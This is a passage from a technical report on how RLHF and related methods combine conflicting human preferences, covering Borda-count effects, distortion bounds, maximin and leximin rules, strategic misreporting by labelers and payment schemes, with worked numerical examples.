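and the pooled reward model turns this into a gap of log(0.585/0.415), or 0.34, in favour of leaving it out. Raising the minority's gap from 10 to 1,000 changes the share by less than 0.00001. In fact, when the majority's gap is 1, any majority above 68.4% wins however strongly the others feel.

As with the divided group described earlier, a population in which everyone shares one mild preference, here a gap of 0.34, would produce the same data. Leaving the information out would be right for that population. No method that uses only unlinked comparisons can tell the two populations apart, so none can always rank responses by their average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who answer without noise, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous model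 of noisy choice.

### The Borda count

With three or more responses, the pooled reward model has to reconcile several vote shares at once. Let D(y′) be the probability that data collection picks y′ for a comparison. At the best-fitting rewards r, a small change in r(y) can't improve the fit, so the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero. This gives, for every response y,

Σ D(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ D(y′) P(y beats y′)

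The right-hand side is the chance that y beats a randomly drawn response, which voting theorists call its Borda score. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for responses drawn uniformly. Halpern and colleagues give the proof above, which works for any D, and trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score.

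Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model, has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues show that the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model. Some developers replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which also discards how close each contest was.

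If people answer without noise, each person's contribution to a response's Borda score is the share of responses that the person ranks below it. Pooled training then amounts to replacing each person's rewards with ranks between 0 and 1. This is a convention for setting the constants and scales, like those compared earlier, though few developers would call it that. One argument for it is that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

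The Borda winner need not be the majority's choice, either. Suppose 60% of people have rewards of 10, 1 and 0 for responses X, Y and Z, 40% have rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and everyone always picks the response with the higher reward. X has the highest average reward, 6 against 1.4 for Y and 0.4 for Z, and wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z. If people compare every pair equally often, Y wins 70% of its comparisons overall and X wins 60%, so the pooled reward model ranks Y first.

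The ranking also depends on which responses the developer happens to collect. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types have these rewards:

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer samples the first two responses equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the sample, the pooled reward model ranks the second response highest, which also has the highest average, but at 4% it ranks the first highest. Adding one paraphrase of the third response could cause this change, and Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies.

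### How much a strong preference counts

*The Sign Estimator* derives the weights for linear rewards, where person i's reward is θᵢ·φ(x, y). If the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled model learns a multiple of a weighted average of the θᵢ. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is that person's chance of choosing the first response. People who answer confidently get a low weight because their p is near 0 or 1.

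*The Sign Estimator* overstates the problem when it concludes that the people who care most have no influence in the limit. Even people with very strong preferences find some pairs close to a tie, and their answers on those pairs keep their weight from falling too fast. Here a person's strength of preference is the standard deviation of their reward gaps across pairs, and their influence is their weight times this strength. Influence is about 0.21 at a strength of 1 and 0.39 at a strength of 10, and it levels off at 0.40. Someone with a strength of 10 therefore has about 1.9 times the influence of someone with a strength of 1, whereas the utilitarian rule would give them ten times as much.

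### Example 2 without names

In Example 2, one party values A at 1, B at 0.4 and C at 0, and an equally large party values them at 0, 0.4 and 1. In the pooled data, A beats B in ½[σ(0.6) + σ(−0.4)] = 52.3% of answers, C beats B equally often, and A and C split evenly. A single reward model fits these shares exactly by giving A and C the same reward and B a reward 0.094 lower.

A population in which everybody agrees, with rewards of 0.094 for A, 0 for B and 0.094 for C, produces exactly the same vote shares as the first population. B is the worst response for everybody in this population, but in the first it is the only response that gives both parties something, and it maximises the response-level minimum. A developer who has only pooled comparisons can't tell which population they came from, and so can't use them to single out B.

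An even split between responses A and C could come from two groups with opposite preferences, from people who are each undecided, or from people who think the responses can't be compared and pick one because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous binary comparisons don't distinguish such cases, even with a better estimator.

Pooled training sometimes favours a compromise. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of people who rate summaries of different lengths. The first type gives long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second reverses these scores, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average, 1 against 1.33, but they win 50.3% of comparisons with each of the other lengths, so the pooled model ranks them first. If the rewards share a common scale, maximin would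 also choose medium summaries. This agreement is a coincidence, because the vote shares don't show who is worst off.

### How much average welfare is lost

A wrong ranking matters little if the responses are almost equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore measure how much average utility a method loses. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same inverse temperature β. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest, as the number of users goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Because distortion is a ratio, it depends on where the utility scale places zero.

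The key quantity is the ratio between the steepest slope of the choice curve σ(βt) and its average slope from t = 0 to t = 1:

K = (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½)

K is close to β/2 when β is large. If users choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is 4.6 and K is 2.3. At β = 10, K is 5.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K once there are many responses. In their construction with β = 10, 1% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 99% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.00202. With these group sizes, every comparison comes out 50–50, so the data don't distinguish the special response from the others. Its average utility is 0.01, while each of the others averages 0.002, a fifth as much. A method can only guess, and with many responses it will almost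 always pick one of the others.

One method matches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy. To see why that is enough, take a user who gets utility u from one response and v from another. The user's chance of choosing the first exceeds ½ by at most

(β/4)u − (σ(β) − ½)v

The Nash policy's average win rate against the best allowed policy is at least ½, so the average of this expression is at least zero. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average utility is at most K times the Nash policy's.

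Ordinary training has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning. If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, it ends up at the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most K², or 25 at β = 10. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the upper bound for Nash learning.

### Why two papers disagree about ordinary training

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially in β, even with the usual limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model. The following numbers fit their construction with β = 10.

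| Response | 4,999 users in 5,000 | 1 user in 5,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |
| Bland | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The niche response beats the excellent one in 0.0245% of comparisons, mostly because of the few people who love it. The bland response beats the excellent one in 0.0223%. If the data contain the excellent response about 22,000 times as often as each of the others, nearly all the evidence about the bland and niche responses comes from comparisons with it. The pooled reward model then ranks niche above bland, even though 73% of direct comparisons between them favour bland.

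The starting model, however, almost never gives the excellent response and splits its answers evenly between the bland and niche ones. The limit on how far training can move the model lets training shift all the answers to bland or all to niche, but hardly any to excellent. Training shifts them to niche, which gives a five-hundredth of what bland would have given.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defended ordinary training in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026). They studied a version that clips the learned rewards. They measured the mismatch between the responses in the data and those of the starting model by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between any response's probabilities under the two. In what they call a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors. In the case Gölz and colleagues had left open,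 where the comparisons use responses drawn from the starting model, the distortion is of order β, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The two results are compatible because the exponential loss requires an enormous mismatch. In the table above, a policy that gave the excellent response 0.02% of the time would double the average utility of the niche response. To rule out such a policy, the starting model's probability of giving the excellent response would have to be below roughly e^(−3,500), so B would be in the thousands. B would also have to grow exponentially with β. By comparison, a response that is 150 times as common in the data as in the starting model's output has a log ratio of 5.

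The verdicts differ mainly because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, while Oko and colleagues bound it and clip the rewards. The second set of assumptions seems closer to practice, particularly for a developer who collects comparisons on the starting model's own responses. Still, the theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* only puts ordinary training close to the best possible guarantee, and at β = 10 even that guarantee allows a fivefold loss. The paper's lay summary goes further, describing the trained model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when there is no mismatch. Gölz and colleagues also show that the loss can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are chosen together, for example by matching popular responses with each other, rather than drawn independently.

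### When the average survives pooling

The utilitarian rule depends only on the mean utility gap between each pair of responses. In populations where the vote share determines at least the sign of that mean, the rule can be applied without knowing who holds which preference.

When gaps are small, averaging the choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging the gaps, because σ(t) is close to the straight line ½ + t/4 near zero. In Example 2, the pooled model puts A above B by 0.094, and the true average gap is 0.1.

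The majority also always prefers the response with the higher average utility when disagreement is symmetric. Suppose the mean utility gap between the first response and the second is t, and for every person whose gap is t + e there is another whose gap is t − e. Two such people are expected to cast σ(t + e) + σ(t − e) of their two votes for the first response. This is more than one exactly when t is positive.

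The sign estimator uses this fact by choosing rewards whose order agrees with as many individual answers as possible, whereas ordinary fitting matches the vote shares as closely as it can. Under symmetry, with unlimited data, the sign estimator ranks responses by their average reward. With linear rewards, its error in estimating the direction of the average preference shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. In simulations with digital twins of real users, which did not impose symmetry, its rankings disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for ordinary fitting.

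As printed, the paper's condition requires only that people's deviations from the mean be symmetric for each response separately, but the gaps between responses have to be symmetric as well. Suppose three equally large groups deviate by (1, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) on two responses with the same average. Each response's deviations are 1, 0 and −1, which is symmetric, yet the first response gets only 47.3% of the votes.

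More importantly, the sign estimator doesn't help when a mild majority faces an intense minority, the case that critics of pooling worry about most. It improves on ordinary training when opinions are spread evenly around the mean, but in this case they are highly asymmetric. In the Pell Grant example, it follows the majority, 58.5% of answers, and leaves the information out, just as ordinary training does.

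Siththaranjan and colleagues give another sufficient condition, which requires no change to how the ordinary pooled model is trained. People's deviations must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. This fits random lapses of judgement better than lasting tastes, since someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next.

### What linked answers add

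Developers can learn more if they know which answers came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation for the vote share. If the gaps for a pair of responses have mean m and variance V,

P(y beats y′) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V

Ordinary training leaves out the second term. A second answer from the same user makes it possible to estimate V, because in a divided population two answers from one person are more alike than answers from two different people. Shirali and colleagues add the missing term to DPO.

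The correction works well when people's preferences differ a little. For A and B in Example 2, it gives 0.5234, and the true share is 0.5235. But in the Pell Grant example, where preferences differ much more (m is −1.2 and V is 19.4), it gives 1.16, which is impossible for a probability. So a developer who needs to protect a minority with strong preferences can't rely on it.

Asking the same person the same question many times goes further. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider d independent answers from each user about the same pair of AI models on the same task. Their simplest successful estimator replaces W wins and d − W losses with

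H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0

and divides by β. They then average the estimates over users. With d = 1 the formula gives plus or minus 1, an ordinary vote. For larger d, its expected value is the first d terms of the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k

where p is the user's chance of choosing the first model. The full series equals β times the user's true gap, and the part left out shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method needs fewer, apart from a constant factor. A version that randomises how many answers it uses needs only a constant number per user on average.

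That constant can be large, depending on how strong preferences can be. In the Pell Grant example, the estimator needs 31 answers from each user before its expected result favours including the information. With 30 answers each, it would give the wrong verdict even with infinitely many users. The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people who have just answered a question will often remember their answer and repeat it. Existing datasets have far fewer answers per user. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

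### Rankings of three or more

Asking one person to rank three responses also links several of their judgements without repeating a question. The rankings can reveal types of people that binary comparisons do not.

The blind spot of binary comparisons comes from the identity σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. If half the population has rewards r and the other half has −r, every comparison comes out 50–50, on every prompt, whatever r is. Adding prompts or people therefore can't reveal r. With three responses, the cancellation fails. Suppose one response has a reward of t and the other two have a reward of 0. If people pick a favourite with probability proportional to exp(reward), the first comes top with probability

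e^t/(e^t + 2) = σ(t − log 2)

Because of the shift by log 2, opposite values of t no longer cancel, and the average over people depends on how widely t varies.

In Example 2, B comes top in 28.6% of rankings in the population with two parties and 31.3% in the population where everybody agrees, although all the pairwise vote shares are the same. With about 1,200 rankings, this difference would equal two standard errors.

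Detecting disagreement is easier than recovering every type. Three responses have six possible orders, which give five independent frequencies. Three types have eight unknowns: two reward gaps for each type and two population shares, so one set of three responses can't determine them all. If rewards are linear in known features, though, each new prompt adds frequencies without adding unknowns, and rankings from enough varied prompts can identify the types and their shares.

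### What maximin and leximin need in addition

Pooling can preserve the average gap because it is a single mean. The minimum depends on which gains and losses fall on the same people, so a developer needs a separate set of rewards for each type. These rewards could come from rankings, known group labels, or a method such as MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts users into groups by their answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposal comes closest to avoiding this step. Their reward model learns a distribution of rewards for each response, and a developer can score the response by a low point of that distribution. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, an ordinary pooled reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. Scoring by the lowest 1% of the distribution reduced this to 13.4%,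 while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method evidently detects some conflicts between standards. It can't identify the worst-off party in general, because the two populations behind Example 2 produce identical comparisons, from which it would learn identical distributions.

Learning a separate reward for each type is still not enough for maximin, because each reward's additive constant remains unknown. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a formula combining the types' rewards for a response can rank responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the data only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes maximin and Nash welfare. The average is allowed only because the result assumes everyone's answers are equally noisy.

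The theorem does not apply to minimising the largest regret, because a type's regret also depends on its rewards for other responses. In Example 2, the regrets are (0, 1) for A, (0.6, 0.6) for B and (1, 0) for C, so a developer who must choose one fixed response picks B. If the policy can randomise, the coin toss between A and C is better, with a regret of 0.5 for each party. The objections to regret described earlier still apply.

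Identifying the types doesn't make it easy to train one policy for all of them. Shirali and colleagues study training directly on comparisons, without reward models, when every type has judged every pair. They find a loss that leads to the utilitarian policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such loss can use the pairs on which types disagree, so a developer has to fit a reward model for each type to learn from those.

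Leximin's choice also depends on the number of types. Suppose two policies are worth (1, 5) and (3, 1) to two types. The lowest values tie at 1, so leximin compares the next lowest and picks the first policy, because 5 is more than 3. If the fitting procedure splits the first type into two identical ones, the lists become (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). The second-lowest values are now 1 and 3, so leximin picks the second policy. Maximin ties the two policies in both cases. The average doesn't change if each type is weighted by its share of the population, since splitting a type also splits its share.

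## Game theory: how people could misreport under each rule

Every method so far assumes that people answer honestly. Someone who knows how the developer will combine the answers may get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report. Neither the utilitarian rule nor maximin is strategyproof. Leximin agrees with maximin whenever the lowest values differ, so most lies that succeed under maximin also succeed under leximin.

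### Overstating and understating

In Example 1, the utilitarian rule picks P, but it switches to R if party 3's rewards are multiplied by more than 2.25. Party 3 can produce that multiplier by choosing R over P almost every time, instead of the 98.2% of the time it would if it answered honestly. Over 50 comparisons, this changes about one answer, which no developer could detect.

The other parties can exaggerate too. Suppose the developer limits rewards to between 0 and 10 and everyone exaggerates as far as the limits allow. Parties 1 and 2 report 10 for P and 0 for the rest, and party 3 reports the reverse. P wins by 20 to 10, as it would in a vote of two to one, and the average no longer reflects how much people care.

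Under maximin, a party gains by reporting low rewards for the policies it dislikes. Party 1 prefers P to R. If it reports rewards of 10, 0 and 0, the lowest value under R drops to 0. A developer who must choose one of the three policies then picks P, whose lowest value is 1. Party 1 gains 4, and party 3, whom the rule was meant to protect, loses 4.

Under the maximin rule, a party can sometimes gain by understating its preferences, because this makes it look worse off. In Example 2, the maximin policy tosses a fair coin between A and C. If party 1 reports half its true rewards, the policy has to choose A two-thirds of the time to equalise the reported values, and party 1's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The closer party 1 seems to indifference, the more often it gets its favourite. Doubling its reported rewards would cut A's share to one-third, although the same exaggeration would make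 the utilitarian rule choose A every time.

Whether a party does better by exaggerating or understating its rewards also depends on the convention for setting levels. If the developer measures gains over the average response in Example 1, party 1 should exaggerate even under maximin. Tripling its rewards raises its reported loss under R to 3, more than party 3's loss of 2.67 under P.

### One lie that beats both rules

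*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelers can manipulate two existing methods, MaxMin-RLHF and Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic method for maximising average welfare. In both of the paper's examples, response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, and so values a at 0.5 and b at 0.75. The labeler misreports by claiming to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first, which lowers the reported value of a to 0 and leaves b at 0.75.

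| Rule | Labeler 2's values for a and b | Scores if labeler 1 is honest | Scores after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total) | 0.5 and 0 | a 1, b 0.75 | a 0.5, b 0.75 |
| Maximin (lowest) | 0.5 and 0.375 | a 0.5, b 0.375 | a 0, b 0.375 |

The choice moves from a to b each time, and labeler 1 gains 0.25. If the maximin policy can randomise, it gives b only four-sevenths of the time, and the gain from lying shrinks to 0.14.

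A single liar can do much more damage than this. Put into numbers, another of the paper's constructions has ten labelers who each value response a at about 1 and response b at 0. An eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. The responses also differ in some feature that nobody cares about, such as their formatting. The eleventh labeler claims to care about it so much that b seems to outweigh everyone else's total, and the utilitarian rule switches to b. True total welfare falls from about 10 to 0.01. (The paper defines welfare as an average but states this loss for the total. The fraction lost is the same.)

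This example works only if the cap on rewards is loose enough for one person to outweigh ten. Min-max scaling would prevent that, since option a would then win by 10 to 1. Even with this scaling, a labeler could misreport by rating an acceptable compromise as worthless.

### Pooling probabilities

Park and colleagues also study a richer kind of feedback, in which each labeler spreads probability over the possible answers instead of choosing one. They call these probabilistic opinions. Their pooling rule, the counterpart of the exponential family described earlier, is

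pooled(a) ∝ (Σ Pᵢ(a)^α)^(1/α)

where Pᵢ(a) is the probability that labeler i gives to answer a. At α = 1 it's the arithmetic average. At α = 0 it becomes the geometric average, which corresponds to averaging rewards. As α goes to minus infinity, it takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In their example, one labeler holds (0.6, 0.4) and all the others hold (0.2, 0.8). The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, and dividing by their sum gives (1/3, 2/3). Now the lone labeler wants the pooled opinion to be (0.6, 0.4). The first minimum will stay at 0.2 because of the others, so the second has to be x, where

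0.2/(0.2 + x) = 0.6

This gives x = 2/15. If the lone labeler reports (13/15, 2/15), the pooled opinion is exactly (0.6, 0.4), however many other labelers there are.

Here is the pooled probability of the first answer with ten labelers under each kind of pooling.

| Pooling | Everyone honest | Lone labeler reports 13/15 | Report needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 33.3% | 60% | 13/15 |
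| Arithmetic average | 24% | 26.7% | None (28% is the most possible) |
| Geometric average | 23.0% | 25.7% | Odds of about 15 million to 1 |

If one of ten labelers lies, the lie moves the arithmetic average of their probabilities a tenth as far as it moves the minimum, because each labeler supplies a tenth of the average. The utilitarian rule, however, uses the geometric average, which doesn't limit how much one labeler can influence the result by giving an extreme enough report. A developer who wants the utilitarian rule to withstand exaggeration therefore needs to cap how strong a preference anyone can express.

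Under the minimum, the others can also misreport. If the lone labeler is honest, any one of the others can report (0.1, 0.9) and get a pooled opinion of exactly (0.2, 0.8). The lone labeler's best reply is then to give the second answer a probability of 1/15, and the two sides can keep replying to each other this way. Each full round of replies divides both minima by six, until both sides claim near-certainty.

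Park and colleagues assume that the lone labeler wants the model to give the first answer 60% of the time. Under the reward models used elsewhere in this report, a labeler who even slightly prefers an answer wants it every time. The labeler can get this by reporting (1, 0), which makes the second minimum 0. If another labeler reports (0, 1), both minima are 0 and the formula gives no result.

### Charging people for their influence

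Park and colleagues' remedy is a payment scheme modelled on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, an auction design in which each participant pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. The developer chooses a measure of distance d between opinions and sets the pooled opinion to whichever q minimises the total distance Σ d(Pⱼ, q) from the reports. Labeler i then pays

cᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} d(Pⱼ, pooled) − min over q of Σ_{j≠i} d(Pⱼ, q)

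The first sum is how far the others are from the pooled opinion, and the second is how far they would have been without labeler i. (The paper prints Pᵢ for Pⱼ here, which its own general definition of the mechanism shows to be a slip.)

To see why honesty is optimal, let pᵢ be the labeler's true opinion, and add the charge to the labeler's distance from the result:

d(pᵢ, pooled) + Σ_{j≠i} d(Pⱼ, pooled) − (a term that labeler i can't affect)

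The developer minimises the first two terms with the reported Pᵢ in place of pᵢ. If a labeler reports honestly, the developer solves the same problem the labeler would, so no other report can give that labeler a better result, whatever the other labelers do.

In the ten-labeler example, with arithmetic pooling and the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance, if the dissenter reports honestly, they end up 0.293 from the pooled opinion and pay 0.041, for a total loss of 0.334. Reporting (13/15, 2/15) instead would reduce the distance to 0.244 but raise the payment to 0.109, for a total loss of 0.353.

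Park and colleagues prove that the scheme maximises social welfare, which they define as the negative of the total distance between people's opinions and the pooled opinion. This differs from both the total reward and the lowest reward. When α is very negative, the pooling rule behaves almost like maximin, but the scheme still maximises a sum, using a distance that penalises large gaps severely.

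Two details limit what the theorem covers. For α = 0, the utilitarian case, the paper uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but with the arguments in the printed order, the arithmetic average is the minimiser. Swapping them gives the geometric average stated in the theorem. As α goes to minus infinity, the distance between any two different opinions grows without limit, so the theorem does not define a charge for the exact minimum, which is the rule Park and colleagues use in their example of manipulation.

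### Could a developer really charge annotators?

Park and colleagues think charging labelers could be practical. They suggest that a government agency could tax labelers, or that a large AI company could adjust what it pays each one. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A developer who already pays labelers could offer a flat fee and deduct the charge, which preserves the incentive to answer truthfully as long as the fee doesn't depend on the labeler's answers. Volunteers and ordinary users, who may care most about the result, would probably leave if they were charged.

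The size of the charges is a more serious problem. In the example with ten labelers, the nine who agree pay about 0.0005 each, and the dissenter pays roughly 85 times as much. A developer who adopts a rule to protect people with unusual preferences would therefore charge them the most.

The proof also assumes that everybody puts the same monetary value on a unit of distance. A rich labeler who would pay three times as much per unit still gains by exaggerating. Labelers can also collude: if two exaggerate in the same direction, each makes the other's influence look less harmful, which lowers the other's charge.

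Payments seem more practical when the participants are a few organisations, each submitting a reward model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) designs a payment rule for this case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to another family of payments, including the Bayesian truth serum, that elicit honest opinions when nobody can check them. If annotators have a stake in the model's behaviour, such a payment would also have to outweigh what they could gain by misreporting to influence it.

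### The price of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments, a strategyproof algorithm for k labelers, meaning one where no labeler can gain by misreporting, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. They do this by turning a strategyproof training algorithm into a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can select three or more outcomes is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Suppose one of ten labelers values response A at 1 and response B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. If the first labeler is the dictator, A wins and average welfare is 0.1, whereas B would give 0.999.

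The printed proof has a gap for policies that randomise. It assumes that a strategyproof rule can only mix dictatorships with rules restricted to two fixed outcomes. But a developer could also pick a labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's two favourite responses, and nobody would gain by lying about their top two. In the proof's hard case, each labeler has a different favourite response, and they all like one other response almost as much. With ten labelers, this rule achieves an average of about 0.55 there, not 0.1. The rule also does badly if the shared response drops to third place but is still worth nearly 1 to everyone, so the bound may well survive with a better example.

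The theorem covers cases where people can have any preferences over many responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues get a more positive result by assuming that rewards are linear in known features and that the model only chooses between two options at a time. A developer can then settle each choice by a vote. As long as an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen, the rule is strategyproof, because exaggerating a preference doesn't change a vote.

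They also show that ordinary pooled training is such a rule if people answer without noise and the model is used on the same mix of choices it was trained on. It then serves everyone exactly as well as a procedure that draws a random labeler for each choice and follows that labeler's preference. Under that procedure, a labeler's answer matters only when that labeler is drawn, so answering honestly is best.

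This seems to contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues, who pointed out that the Borda count behind pooled training can reward misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the point and concludes that developers should treat data collection as an incentive design problem. In the earlier example, Y overtakes X, the majority's favourite, but the majority can prevent this by pretending to like Y least. Y's share of wins then falls from 70% to 40%, Z gets 50% and X comes first with 60%.

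Both claims are right, but about different uses of the reward model. The lie works when the policy searches for the single highest-scoring response, because an answer about Y and Z then affects whether X wins. It fails when the model chooses between two options with the probabilities it learned. Developers usually train a policy to seek high rewards, so the Borda warning seems to describe practice better. Noise in people's choices also gives them a reason to misreport, since someone who would honestly pick an option 73% of the time gains by picking it every time.

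Drawing a labeler at random gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. In Example 1, party 3 gets an expected value of 2.33 under this rule, compared with 1 under the utilitarian rule and 5 under maximin. In the Pell Grant example, the rule includes the information only 20% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses can wipe out almost all the achievable welfare. In their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because a minority with strong preferences seldom faced a majority with mild ones.

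*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses a weaker requirement than full strategyproofness. It assumes that each group wants only to make its favourite response as likely as possible, and it bounds how much a group can gain by lying. Its method aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size, and a group does best under it by naming its true favourite.

### The median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own proposal replaces the average with a median:

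1. Fit each labeler's weights on the features, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
3. Score every policy by the least favourable medians within the margins, and choose the policy with the best score.

Suppose five labelers put weights of −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 on brevity. If the labeler whose weight is 3 reports 300 instead, the average jumps from 1.1 to 60.5, but the median stays at 1. That labeler can only move the median down, away from their true weight.

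The protection depends on the strong assumption that policies can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. When features are hard to separate, as brevity and thoroughness are, a labeler might misstate the weight on one to influence the other. If the assumption holds, the best policy raises or lowers each feature as far as possible, depending on the sign of its median weight. With accurate estimates, the algorithm therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

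With k labelers, n answers from each and d features, the guarantees are roughly

gain from lying ≤ κ √(d/n)

average welfare lost ≤ √(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ is large if a labeler's comparisons say little about some possible policy. It has to cover every policy, because a lie could push the result anywhere. κ* concerns only the best policy. If κ* is 1, the last term falls below the one before it only when n exceeds k³, which for 100 labelers means a million answers each. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may do better in practice.

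As more labelers join, the median approaches the mean in symmetric populations, but not in general. The argument that the √(d/k) term shrinks assumes that it always does, and relies on a lemma that is false as stated. In the Pell Grant example, the mean weight on including the information is positive, but the median stays negative as a large sample grows. The algorithm would therefore leave the information out, as pooled training does.

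## Simulations and language-model experiments

Measuring how much protecting the worst-off party lowers the average reward would require learning one set of party rewards, training one policy to maximize the average and another to maximize the lowest value, and scoring both policies on both measures. None of the five studies in this section does exactly that. Four use invented parties, and the fifth has real annotators but never combines their rewards into a policy. However, one simulation publishes its true rewards, so we can calculate the reduction directly in that case.

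### A simulation with known rewards

Zhong and colleagues simulate 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses to each prompt. The parties form three clusters of eight. Each cluster cares about a different trait, and its members differ only in how strongly they care, by at most 5%. Without those small differences, the rewards are as follows.

| Response | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
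|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1, first prompt | 3.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Specialist 1, other two prompts | 3.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Specialist 2 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Specialist 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Compromise | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Four neutral responses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference response | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The simulation adds 8.5 to every reward so that Nash welfare is defined. The next table omits this constant and gives the best deterministic policy under each rule, which we can work out from the rewards above.

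| Policy | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average: specialist 1 on every prompt | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 | 0.78 | −0.58 |
| Best Nash welfare: specialist 1 on the first prompt, 2 and 3 on the others | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Best minimum: specialist 2 or 3 on the first prompt, the remaining two specialists on the others | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
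| Compromise on every prompt | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Moving from the utilitarian policy to the maximin policy lowers the average by 0.083 and raises the lowest value by 1.25, 15 times as much. The trade-off is this favorable because, by design, the three specialist responses have nearly the same average reward, so choosing among them hardly affects the total but determines who benefits. If specialist 1 were much better on average than the others, sharing the prompts among the clusters would lower the average more.

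Zhong and colleagues then hide the rewards and test how well several methods recover them from comparisons. Every party compares each of the other eight responses with the reference response. Half of the parties in each cluster supply n comparisons and the other half supply 2n. The experiment varies n from 150 to 3,000, with 100 repetitions at each value. Only three of the responses' 24 features affect anyone's reward.

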